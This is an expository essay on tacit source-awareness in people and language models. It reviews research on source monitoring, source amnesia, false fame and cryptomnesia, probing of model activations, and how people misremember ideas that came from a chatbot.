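# Tacit Source-Awareness in Human Experts and Language Models

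## What does it mean to be aware of a source?

Source-awareness is sensitivity to where a claim comes from. People show it when they believe something more readily because a good newspaper printed it, or doubt it because a stranger posted it online. The awareness is tacit when they can't state the rule they followed, which is often the case because they judge quickly. Psychologists have long studied how people remember and misremember their sources. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, develop anything similar from training on enormous amounts of text that varies widely in quality.

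Suppose a woman reads in a medical reference work that a certain herbal tea weakens a common blood-pressure drug, and on another day reads the same sentence in an anonymous forum post. Because the wording is identical, any difference in how the two encounters affect her must come from the source. The source can affect her at four points. While reading, she may notice what kind of text it is (*source recognition*). She may take in less from the post than from the reference work, so that she would hold the claim less firmly if she had seen only the post (*source-weighted learning*). A month later, she may be able to tell a friend where she heard about the tea (*source recall*). When she decides whether to give up the tea, she may give the claim more or less weight depending on who made it (*source-weighted judgement*).

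Ordinary speech runs these together ("she knows better than to trust that site"), but a person can have some without the others. *Source Monitoring*, by Johnson and Mitchell, mentions the everyday problem of whether one read about a space alien invasion in a tabloid or in a news magazine. A man might read a tabloid at the dentist's, recognise it as one, and disbelieve its story about a government minister. By the summer he has forgotten the tabloid but not the story, and he repeats it as fact. He recognised the source correctly but later failed to recall it, and so he misjudged the story. Another man can name the website and the date but never realised that the site was a joke, so he has recall without recognition. The woman with the tea might recognise and recall that her only authority was an anonymous post, yet throw the packet away regardless, so that neither ability governs what she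 does. An editor with two signed reports on her desk can weigh them by their authors without remembering anything.

Source-weighted learning is the hardest to detect because it may outlast every other sign of the source. Someone who skimmed a badly spelt post may later have a hunch about the tea but no idea where she got it, and her low opinion of the post may show only in how faint the hunch is.

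The four abilities partly depend on one another. A reader has to register something about a source while reading for it to have any effect later. But she can do so without recognizing what kind of source it is. For example, bad spelling may put her off before she has formed any view of what sort of site she is on. Success at one of these abilities is therefore weak evidence for another, in a person or a machine.

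### Item memory and source memory

Psychologists have established terms for part of this, source memory and item memory. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* (Huang and Shanks, 2021) defines source memory as memory for where, when or how a person acquired a piece of information. Item memory is memory for the thing itself and does not require remembering its context. The paper gives the example of a good meal. Remembering the dish is item memory, while remembering which restaurant served it is source memory, which a person needs in order to go back and order it again.

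Experimenters usually test item memory and source memory in sequence. In *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) showed people nouns at the top or bottom of a screen. Participants later said whether each word was old or new and, if they called it old, where it had appeared. Brain-imaging studies work in much the same way. According to *Neural subnetwork signatures distinguishing source and item memory retrieval*, a meta-analysis of 66 of them, the "source" is typically a location on the screen or the kind of judgement a participant made about the item while studying it. The top of a screen is no more trustworthy than the bottom, so a person could score perfectly on such a test and still be very bad at telling a reliable newspaper from an unreliable one.

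Source memory is more fragile than item recognition. Huang and Shanks note that poor attention during learning harms source memory more, and that studies of amnesic patients, patients with frontal lobe damage and older people have found impaired source memory but preserved item recognition. Healthy people experience a milder form, which psychologists call the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon, when they are sure they recognize a face but can't remember where from.

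The boundary between item and source is less firm than the terms suggest. *Relationship Between Item and Source Memory* sets out the view that the two do not differ in kind, since whatever a person attends to becomes the item and the rest becomes the source. Some researchers have argued that ordinary recognition tests are themselves source tests, because every participant has met the word "river" before and must judge whether they met it on this list. The view about attention fits claims well, though. A reader attends to the sentence's claim about the tea, and what she learns about the claim's origin is mostly incidental.

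### What makes the awareness tacit

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge on what people pick up without focusing on it. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). His first example is a cyclist who can keep his balance but cannot explain how, and may even have an entirely wrong theory about it.

Polanyi distinguished *focal* awareness of a thing, which is attending to it, from *subsidiary* awareness, which is relying on it to attend to something else. A batsman watches the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat he misses the stroke. A person reading a friend's mood attends to the mood and relies on small facial movements that she could describe only vaguely. Polanyi extended the point to trained experts. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside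 under a teacher, and a taxonomist needs years of practice before he can reliably classify new insect specimens.

Judging a source by its look has the same structure. The woman reading the forum post attends to the claim about the tea. She relies on the overconfident tone and the missing author and date, and may be unable to list these cues afterwards. *Tacit source-awareness* is this kind of sensitivity, in which a claim's origin shapes the reader's judgement without a stated rule or a conscious check.

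Tacit knowledge can be conscious or unconscious. Polanyi's skier is intensely aware of controlling his whole body but cannot say by what principles he stays upright. At the other extreme, Polanyi cites an experiment in which a person learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. So an editor who knows she distrusts a manuscript but cannot say why has tacit source-awareness, and so does a reader who never notices her own distrust. Tacit knowledge can also become explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and an editor can work out afterwards what bothered her about the manuscript.

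Tacit source-awareness differs from an explicit memory of the source. A memory such as "I read it in an anonymous post in March" is about one episode and can be checked. The tacit skill isn't tied to any one episode. It works on texts the person has never seen, and it survives after she has forgotten every text that taught it to her. It is also more evident in what she believes and does than in what she can report. Polanyi describes an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. They came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. Asking people which cues they use can therefore miss a skill that is clear from their behaviour.

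### What a language model is made of

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple computing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's *weights*, or parameters. The network takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a trained model given "The Eiffel Tower is in" assigns a high probability to "Paris". A chatbot produces answers by repeating this step.

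The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In *pretraining*, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, adjusting its weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a chosen, usually much smaller set of material to improve the model in some field or change how it behaves.

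In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed while its *context*, the text it is currently reading, changes. The claim about the tea can therefore be in the model's weights, because documents in its training data contained it, or in its context, because a user has just pasted in the forum post. As the model reads, each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called *activations*, are the model's working state while it processes that text.

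Activations mean nothing to the eye, so researchers train small classifiers to read them. The simplest is the *linear probe*. It takes the list of activations *h* at some point in the network, multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *w* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe accurately predicts a property of the text on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property. However, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, the model may not use that information.

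Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used probes to test whether a model was answering from its weights or from its context. They first checked whether the model could supply a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name so that the model had to draw on its weights; otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to take it from the context. A linear probe that blended the activations of all layers, read at the first token of the answer, told the two situations apart with a score of 0.91 to 0.92 out of 1 in three mid-sized models. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some, but far from all, of the probe's success. The probe separates memory from reading but does not identify which training document a remembered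 name came from.

The four abilities involve a model's activations, weights and context in different ways. Source recognition would show in the activations while the model reads. Source-weighted learning would affect how much training on a document changes the weights. Source recall has to rely on the weights alone, because the document is no longer in the context. Source-weighted judgement is easiest to see when the context contains two conflicting documents, though it can also involve a conflict between the context and what the model learned in training.

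Philosophers disagree about whether the word "tacit" suits a machine. Budding borrows an account from the philosopher Martin Davies, who placed tacit knowledge between storing a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs conforms to a rule about pointed and floppy ears, but it may conform equally well to a rule about pupil shape, so its behaviour on those pictures does not show which rule it uses. For Davies, tacit knowledge requires a structure inside the system that produces the behaviour. He denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding argues that language models can, but grants that many philosophers would hesitate to call the result knowledge.

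The warning about conformity matters more here than the word. Budding recalls an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because every horse picture in its training set had a watermark. A watermark usually shows where a picture came from, so the network was in effect using a cue to the source to identify the animal. A language model that seems wary of anonymous posts could be making the reverse mistake, reacting to bad spelling whatever the source.

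### Why a model keeps no obvious record of its sources

Suppose the training data contain both the reference work and the forum post. Training proceeds in batches, and in its simplest form one step changes the weights θ like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla L(x_i; \theta_t)$$

*L* measures how badly the model predicted the tokens of text *x*, and the gradient ∇*L* gives the direction of change in the weights that would make the predictions worse fastest. The minus sign therefore moves the weights in the opposite direction, towards better predictions. *B* is the number of texts in the batch, and η is a small number that keeps the step short. The procedure averages the changes from all the documents in a batch, and the next batch changes the same weights again. Where the reference work and the forum post contain the same sentence, they change the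 weights in much the same direction. The finished weights are a running total of these updates and do not record them individually.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how a model changes each time it encounters a passage in training. They wrote passages about invented things, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, and inserted them into the continuing pretraining of OLMo, a model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. Then they tracked the probability the model gave to the right words in 1,800 fill-in-the-blank tests. The probability jumped after each encounter with a passage, then sank back as training moved on to other text. Ten encounters, spaced 100 steps apart, raised it further than one did. Repeating a passage word for word produced a larger rise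 than paraphrasing it but also faster forgetting, and by the end of the run both methods had reached about the same level.

Facts that a model recalls reliably tend to be ones that appeared often in its training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training data correlated at 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled it correctly. A model may therefore have learned a common fact from a great many documents that each contributed a little, rather than from any single one. Brink and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that no single parameter in the network encodes such a fact either.

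Standard pretraining also does not reward a model for keeping track of sources. It rewards predicting the text, and a document's identity matters only if it appears in that text. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious" to the sources of what they have learned. Getting a model to cite its training documents required adding an identifier to each one and then training the model to produce it.

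The source may still leave a trace. A reference work and a forum post differ in vocabulary, layout and the other claims they contain, and any of these differences may affect the weights along with the claim itself. According to Johnson and Mitchell, human memories typically carry no label stating their origin either, and people work it out, often correctly, from whatever details they recall.

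## How do people work out where a memory came from?

The idea that people infer a memory's origin from its details grew out of research on the narrower problem of how people tell what happened from what they only imagined. In the 1970s, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and John Bransford read people short stories. In one, a spy threw a secret document into the fireplace just in time. Listeners later claimed to have heard that the spy burned the document, but the story never said so, and the fire may not even have been lit. They had drawn the conclusion themselves and then mistaken it for something they heard. In *Reality Monitoring*, Johnson recalls wondering what keeps people from making up their memories entirely if they add to them so freely.

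In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term *reality monitoring* for the processes by which people tell memories of outside events from memories of their own thoughts. A man relies on these processes when he tries to remember whether he took his pill this morning or only thought about taking it. Johnson and Raye proposed that, on average, memories of real events contain more sensory detail and more about time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced them. So the man probably took the pill if he remembers the bitter taste and the cold glass, and probably didn't if he remembers only telling himself to take it. According to *Monitoring what is real*, Johnson and Raye suggested that people either weigh such features together or compare the memory with earlier ones of a similar kind.

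These differences hold only on average, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (2026) considers why imagination is similar enough to perception for people to confuse the two. Someone working out whether a couch will fit through a door needs to imagine its shape but not its colour. If people only ever imagined bare shapes, they could recognise a real experience by its fine detail, but imagining detail is useful. For example, after food poisoning, a person may benefit from avoiding other foods that look or taste like the one that made her ill, and to do this she needs to call to mind how it looked and tasted.

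People may use an even simpler rule to tell whether they are seeing something now or imagining it. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023) proposes that they add up what they see and what they imagine, and call the result real if it is strong enough. If so, people with vivid imagery should make more mistakes. In one experiment, participants who mistook a real stimulus for imagination had reported more vivid imagery on earlier trials than those who judged it correctly (2.48 against 2.11 on average). The difference appeared only when the stimulus matched what they were imagining, and it was barely statistically significant.

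### The source monitoring framework

In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay extended the account from telling thought from reality to identifying the sources of memories in general. Their *source monitoring framework* also covers how people work out which of two people said something, and whether they said something aloud or only thought it.

The process starts during the event. An event has many features, such as a voice, a room, a mood and the person's thoughts, and the brain has to bind some of them together for them to be useful later. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, is central to this binding. Poor attention, or concentrating on one's own feelings instead of the event, seems to harm source memory by weakening this binding.

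Later, something brings a few of these features back to mind. None of them is a label, so the person has to judge which source would have left such a memory:

- **Perceptual detail.** A news story that someone remembers hearing but not seeing probably came from the radio, not television.
- **Time and place.** A memory set in a particular waiting room points to whatever the person read or heard there.
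- **Emotion.** Remembered alarm may fit a phone call better than a textbook.
- **Traces of mental effort.** Remembering the struggle to find a phrase suggests that the phrase was one's own.
- **Plausibility.** A woman who remembers talking to someone she has never met can conclude that she imagined it.

Usually the judgement is quick and effortless (*heuristic*, in the framework's terms). Sometimes a person checks more slowly (*systematic* judgement). In an example from *Source Monitoring*, someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recalls that Frank was out of town that day. People check like this more often when a mistake would be serious. They also change how much evidence they require, so the same faint memory might be good enough for gossip but not for court testimony.

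Correct and incorrect attributions come from the same process. After hearing a list with words such as "thread", "haystack" and "sharp", many people remember hearing "needle", which was not on the list. They presumably thought of the word while listening, and their memory of the thought was similar enough to a memory of hearing the word that they confused the two. The framework also helps explain why patients with frontal lobe damage sometimes sincerely report events that never happened. Frontal regions seem to be critical for evaluating memories, so these patients could retrieve many memories and still be unable to judge where they came from.

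Working out a source takes longer than recognising an item. Tanyas and colleagues review experiments that made people answer after varying delays, in which people could generally recognise an item before they could identify its source. They also tested whether people begin retrieving the source while still deciding if they know the item. If so, expecting a source question should make people gather evidence about the item more slowly. They found no significant slowing, although the two processes may still partly overlap.

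### Does the mind store source tags?

In *Consider the Source* (2000), the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that people do store labels for some information. They start with a simple animal mind that acts on everything it stores. Such a mind doesn't need to mark information as true, because it treats none of it as false. But it would be easy to exploit if it learned from others, who may be lying or mistaken. Cosmides and Tooby therefore propose that humans evolved a way to store a claim with a *source tag* that limits its use. Someone can store "Homer says that Odysseus told Achilles that he ought to be happy among the dead" and reason about what follows in the story without concluding anything about the dead.

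Tagging beliefs with their sources lets people correct them later. If a woman discovers that her neighbour makes things up, she can lower her confidence in everything she has tagged with his name. Without the tags, she can't find those beliefs or the further conclusions she drew from them. But maintaining tags takes mental resources. Cosmides and Tooby argue that the mind should let a tag fade once other evidence has sufficiently confirmed the claim or a trusted source has vouched for it. Few people remember who told them that apples are edible. On this view, some source amnesia (remembering a fact but forgetting its origin) saves resources, though it leaves people unable to remove misinformation from a source they wrongly trusted.

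Cosmides and Tooby cite a 1991 experiment by Gerrig and Prentice as evidence. People read a story containing claims such as "Most forms of mental illness are contagious" and then judged what was true in the real world. They judged claims that conflicted with their knowledge faster than claims that agreed with it, and faster still when the setting suggested that the questions would come from the story. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that readers stored the conflicting claims separately and perhaps with a tag. A tag could explain the result but isn't necessary, because bizarre claims are distinctive and readers may simply have remembered reading them in the story.

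The two views partly agree. Under the framework, memories *typically* lack a single label, which leaves room for exceptions, and under the tag view, many tags disappear. The views differ over how people identify a source they still know something about. If people read a tag, their answer should depend on that memory alone, but if they infer the source, other memories should be able to mislead them.

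People can mistake the source of a memory when it resembles other memories. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen. For example, someone who imagined a lollipop might be more likely to remember seeing one after looking at a magnifying glass. The errors increased with the number of similar objects people had seen. *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall* reports that people confused actions they had performed with actions they had watched, in both directions, and attributes this to features the two kinds of memory share. These experiments show that people infer the source of a memory, but they don't rule out source tags, because people might infer the source only after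 the tag has gone.

*A novel paradigm to assess storage of sources in memory* (Symeonidou and Kuhlmann, 2021) reports an experiment that makes it harder to argue that people store a source as a tag with the speaker's name. The 146 participants heard words from one of two speakers, who also had a name and a picture. In the usual test, they read each word and said who had spoken it. In a second test, they heard each word in both voices, and their source memory improved, which means that they had stored information about the speakers that they couldn't reach in the first test. The gain was largest when the two speakers were similar. Similarity should make a source harder to retrieve if people remember the speaker's features, but not if they store a name tag.

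A sharper test would use the prediction that the mind discards a claim's source tag once it trusts the claim. An experimenter could have one speaker make two equally believable claims, then confirm one and leave the other open, giving participants equal exposure to both. If the prediction is right, people should forget sooner who made the confirmed claim. The source monitoring framework gives no particular reason to expect this, provided the confirmation doesn't create a competing memory. Playing the speaker's voice at the end would help show whether the source information was lost or only hard to retrieve. For now, the evidence favours the view that people infer the source of voices, pictures and actions. It is less informative about claims that a person deliberately stores as someone else's, the cases Cosmides and Tooby care about most.

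### How researchers score source memory

In the standard test, people first judge whether an item is old or new, then say which source it came from. Researchers usually score the test by *source accuracy*. The HED Task Catalog's *Source Memory Task* defines this as the proportion of recognised items that a person attributes to the right source.

Suppose a woman hears 100 words, half in each of two voices. She later recognises 80 of them and names the right voice for 60 of those. Her source accuracy is 60/80, or 75%. The 20 words she didn't recognise don't count towards this score because they reflect her item memory.

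She would have been right about half the time by guessing, however. If she truly remembers the voice for a proportion *d* of the recognised words and guesses evenly for the rest, her accuracy *P* is

$$P = d + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = 2P - 1 = 0.5$$

In other words, she remembered the voice for 40 words, guessed for the other 40 and was lucky with 20 of them.

The correction for guessing works only if guesses are unrelated to the right answer, and often they aren't. Suppose the items are household objects and the sources are two rooms. A man recognises 80 objects, 60 of which were in the room where one would expect them, such as a toothbrush in the bathroom. He doesn't remember which room any of them was in, so he assigns each one to the room where it usually belongs. He too gets 60 out of 80, and the correction gives a source memory of 0.5 when the true figure is zero.

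*Multinomial processing tree models* deal with this by describing each possible route to an answer and estimating how often people take it. Batchelder and Riefer introduced them to this field in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring* (1990). For an object that was in the kitchen, a standard version is

$$P(\text{answers kitchen}) = D\,d + D(1-d)\,g + (1-D)\,b\,g$$

Here *D* is the probability of recognising the object, *d* the probability of then remembering its room, *g* the probability of guessing "kitchen", and *b* the probability of guessing that an unrecognised object is old. A person can reach the right answer by remembering both object and room, by recognising the object and guessing the room, or by guessing twice. *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation* uses the same steps to measure whether people remember which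 faces belonged to cheaters. New items help to estimate how people guess, because nobody can remember the source of something they never studied. When people wrongly call a new item old, the source they choose shows their guessing bias.

A simplified calculation shows how the separation works. Among recognised objects, let *C*<sub>E</sub> be the accuracy for objects in the expected room and *C*<sub>U</sub> the accuracy for those in the unexpected room. If people remember both kinds equally well and otherwise guess the expected room with probability *g*, then

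$$C_E = d + (1-d)g, \qquad C_U = d + (1-d)(1-g), \qquad d = C_E + C_U - 1$$

The man was right about every expected object and none of the unexpected ones, so *d* = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A person who scored 75% on both kinds of object would get 0.5, as before.

Riefer, Hu and Batchelder showed in *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* that several response biases can interact to distort conclusions about source memory. They used a multinomial model to separate these biases from memory in two new experiments.

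In these models, remembering a source is all or nothing. In signal detection models, people have more or less evidence for each source and choose according to a cut-off. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* compared a model of each kind across five experiments and found them about equally good at capturing bias. The all-or-nothing model seems closer to the idea that a memory carries a tag naming its source, and the graded one to the idea that people infer the source, but how well either works as a measuring tool can't settle which describes the mind correctly.

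### Guessing from expectations

Psychologists call organised general knowledge, such as what belongs in a kitchen, a *schema*. *Memory and metamemory for social interactions* describes a typical experiment in which people see 64 kitchen and bathroom items, each presented in one of the two rooms. They then pick out these items from a set that includes 32 new ones and say which room each was in. Raw accuracy tends to be higher for items that were presented in the expected room. Expectations may help people remember the room, or may just help them guess it.

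Multinomial analyses suggest that schemas change what people guess when they have forgotten the source, but not their ability to remember it, according to the research summary in *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* (2023). People also base their guesses on what they learn during the experiment. If most of the kitchen items they studied were in the bathroom, they tend to guess "bathroom" for a kitchen item about as often as kitchen items appeared there, which is known as *probability matching*.

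Guessing a source from expectations is often sensible. Someone who has forgotten where she read a detailed drug warning will often be right to guess that it was a medical reference work. But she will make the same guess about an anonymous post that sounds medical, and so trust it more than she should.

People also tend to believe they remember expected sources better than unexpected ones, even when they don't. According to its title, *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* (2025) found that changing people's beliefs only partly corrects this illusion.

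### Forgetting what one wrote with a chatbot

Writing with a chatbot creates a new version of the reality-monitoring problem, because the writer has to separate her own ideas from fluent text that she requested, chose and perhaps reworked. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can do this after about a week.

The 184 participants, from Britain and the United States, came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the sea. They then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so some items were entirely their own, some came from the chatbot at both stages, and others were mixed. When they used the chatbot, they had to copy its words and could edit them only by deleting. In the later test, they saw their 40 sentences among 20 unfamiliar ones. For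 each sentence they remembered, they said whether they had used the chatbot for the idea and for the wording.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
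| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they correctly remembered whose idea it was only 37.7% of the time, less often than they would have by guessing at random. They usually remembered the idea as their own. The source monitoring framework suggests that people may have taken traces of the effort of writing the sentence as a sign that they had thought of the idea too.

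Guessing probably contributed as well. Applying the simplified formula to the sentences people wrote themselves gives *d* = 0.924 + 0.377 − 1, or about 0.30. On that rough estimate, they remembered the idea's source 30% of the time, and when they didn't, they guessed "mine" nearly nine times in ten. For sentences the chatbot wrote, the same calculation gives 0.43, and most guesses were "the chatbot". The high scores for unmixed work may therefore be partly due to people assuming that the idea and the wording came from the same source, which is true in those cases.

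Using a multinomial model, Zindulka and colleagues estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When people had forgotten the source, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the chatbot. The researchers modelled ideas and sentences separately because a joint model didn't fit, so these estimates can't show how much people used a sentence to judge where its idea came from.

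The sentences were also easier to attribute because participants could see them during the test. More than half said that style, such as tone, grammar or British spelling, had sometimes helped them decide. Some of their success therefore came from recognizing the source rather than recalling it. The researchers reply that people in other studies identify AI-written text only 50% to 55% of the time, far below the 79% to 92% here. That comparison is not quite fair, because a person may find it easier to tell a chatbot's style from her own than from a stranger's.

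Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. When they had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they were 55 points less accurate than they were for work that was entirely theirs, but only about five points less confident. If anything, they were slightly more confident about these ideas when they were mistaken.

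## What happens when a claim is remembered and its source is forgotten?

The people who mistook a chatbot's idea for their own still knew they had encountered it in the experiment, but some patients with brain damage remember information without remembering the occasion on which they learned it. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that can follow years of heavy drinking. A few minutes later she could give details from the story but denied that anyone had read it to her. She thought the details were just ideas that had crossed her mind.

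### Source amnesia in patients

*Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) tested this observation in an experiment that separated two errors. A person shows *source forgetting* if she remembers being told a fact in the experiment but names the wrong teller, and *source amnesia*, in a stricter sense than usual, if she knows the fact but doesn't remember being told it there. Earlier studies could not compare the two errors. Their patients had only one possible source to name, and their healthy participants had to choose between the experimenters' sources, so nobody could answer "I read it in a newspaper".

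The eight patients had severe memory disorders from causes that included Alzheimer's disease, head injury and encephalitis. A man and a woman sat at opposite ends of a table and asked questions with invented answers, such as what job Bob Hope's father had (fireman). They told the patient each answer, then repeated the question after one or four others. If a patient guessed the invented answer the first time, they called it wrong and gave a different one, so that a correct answer later had to come from memory. They also included easy questions about real facts, such as which sport Babe Ruth played, so that "school" or "television" would sometimes be a natural answer about where the patient had learned a fact.

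The patients recalled 30% of the invented answers. For 39% of those, they did not remember that either experimenter had told them. They mostly said they had guessed the answer or worked it out, but one woman who had just learned that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats said she had seen it in a newspaper article.

For comparison, 24 students heard 54 invented facts and took a test either 20 minutes or a week later. Those tested after a week recalled about as few facts as the patients had.

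| Group | Facts recalled | Right experimenter | Wrong experimenter | Neither experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, after seconds or minutes | 30% | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| Students, after 20 minutes | 55% | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Students, after a week | 31% | 58% | 36% | 6% |

The last three columns divide the facts that people recalled. Over the week, the students became three times as likely to confuse the two experimenters, but they rarely forgot that a fact came from one of them. When the patients credited an experimenter, they picked the right one 61% of the time, close to the students' 64%. So the main difference between the groups was whether people remembered the session at all. Schacter and colleagues grant that students might show source amnesia after months or years, but by then the students would presumably recall far fewer facts than the patients did.

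The share of recalled facts that patients failed to credit to the experimenters ranged from 6% to 100%. Patients who did worse on two tests sensitive to frontal lobe damage, sorting cards by a changing rule and listing words that begin with a given letter, tended to have more source amnesia (a correlation of 0.74). The patients' scores on these tests did not correlate significantly with how many facts they recalled. Amnesia usually results from damage to the medial temporal lobes or the diencephalon, but frontal damage can markedly change how amnesia affects memory (Schacter, 1987).

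It is less clear whether frontal damage alone can cause source amnesia. Schacter and colleagues tested four more patients, who sorted cards as badly as the first eight but had no severe amnesia. None of them showed source amnesia, so the team concluded that high rates of it require a severe memory impairment. But in *Source Memory Impairment in Patients with Frontal Lobe Lesions* (1989), Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire found that their patients recalled newly learned facts as well as healthy people did but made many more mistakes about where they had learned them, often naming television or something they had read. Schacter's four patients are weak evidence against this finding because they recalled only about 16 facts in all (17% of 24 facts each). Even if their true error rate were one in ten, they would make no errors in 16 facts nearly a fifth of the time.

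Frontal lobe decline may also contribute to the weaker source memory of older people. According to *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*, those with poor source memory often do badly on tests of frontal lobe function too.

### False fame

People often don't treat a fact with caution when they lack its source, as Larry Jacoby and his colleagues showed in 1989. Students read a list of made-up names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and later picked out the famous people from a longer list that included some of these names. Literary Hub's *All Publicity is Good Publicity* recounts that students who judged the names straight after reading them knew that Weisdorf wasn't famous. A day later, students were inclined to judge the names they had read as famous, because the names still felt familiar and they mistook this familiarity for fame.

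A day's delay changes many things at once. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, produced the same error within one session by distracting people. Forty students read 40 names aloud. Half of the students also listened to a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever they heard three odd numbers in a row. The experimenters then told everyone that none of the names they had read were famous, so anyone who remembered reading a name could immediately reject it.

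Students who had read the list with full attention called 19% of its non-famous names famous, compared with 31% of new non-famous names, so remembering the list helped them avoid this mistake. Distracted students made it more often with names from the list (27%) than with new ones (17%). On a separate test, the distracted students recognised 30% of the names they had read, compared with 63% for those who had read with full attention.

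Distraction could have weakened the memory of reading the names, the feeling of familiarity, or both. Jacoby and colleagues estimated how often students called a name famous when they did *not* recognise it, assuming that they rejected every name they did recognise:

$$P(\text{famous} \mid \text{unrecognised}) = \frac{P(\text{famous})}{1 - P(\text{recognised})}$$

For old names, this gives 0.19/0.37, or 51%, with full attention and 0.27/0.70, or 39%, with distraction. For new names, the figures are 31% and 19%. In both groups, having read a name raised the chance of calling it famous by 20 percentage points if the student did not recognise it. On this estimate, distraction reduced students' ability to correct for familiarity without reducing the familiarity itself.

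In a further experiment, students read the names with full attention but had to monitor the digits while judging fame. They called 28% of the old names famous and 14% of the new ones, while undistracted students called 13% of the old names famous and 18% of the new. The distracted students had presumably stored as much about the list as the others, but they were too busy to use it. The researchers excluded 11 distracted students for missing too many digits. Students who did badly at this task tended to judge names like undistracted students, perhaps because they kept trying to remember the list. A person can therefore be capable of source recall and still fail at source-weighted judgement because she doesn't stop to think where she met the name.

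Jacoby and colleagues describe this using Polanyi's distinction between a tool and an object of attention. The students used their memory of the list as a tool for judging fame without examining the memory itself. To discount the familiarity, they had to turn their attention to the memory and ask where it came from, which takes effort. Macmillan's textbook page *Memory for Names* reports that explicitly telling people to monitor their sources can overcome the effect.

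### Unintended plagiarism

People can also mistake a remembered idea for a new one, which psychologists call *cryptomnesia*. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had copied "He's So Fine" in his song "My Sweet Lord", and accepted that he might have done so subconsciously.

Alan Brown and Dana Murphy studied the phenomenon in the laboratory in 1989. Students in groups of four took turns naming members of categories, such as kinds of bird. They then tried to recall only their own examples, and afterwards to think of new ones that nobody had mentioned. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes a summary of the results, in which 75% of participants plagiarised at least once when recalling their own examples and 70% did when producing new ones. Even so, only about 3% to 9% of all answers were plagiarised.

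Even those may include answers that people knew were doubtful. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that Brown and Murphy required participants to recall as many examples as they had originally given. Someone who could remember only three of her four examples had to write something for the fourth, and might knowingly have written another person's. The error also occurs in tasks other than listing birds. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people who took turns with a computer to find words in puzzles plagiarised considerably more than Brown and Murphy's students had.

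Hollins and colleagues found that people gave away credit for their own ideas more often than they took credit for a partner's, although the word "plagiarism" suggests the opposite. Pairs of people produced ideas together, and later some recalled their own ideas while others recalled their partner's, a task that earlier experiments had left out. People recalling their partner's ideas included their own more often than people recalling their own included their partner's. This was partly because people's own ideas came to mind more easily, whichever ideas they were looking for. Both errors became more common after a delay, which the researchers traced entirely to poorer checking of the ideas that came to mind.

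Hollins and colleagues describe earlier experiments with groups of different sizes, in which people who had contributed a larger share of the ideas claimed more of other people's ideas as their own and credited fewer of their own to others. People who had forgotten where an idea came from would show this pattern, without any vanity, if they made the sensible guess that it came from whoever had contributed most.

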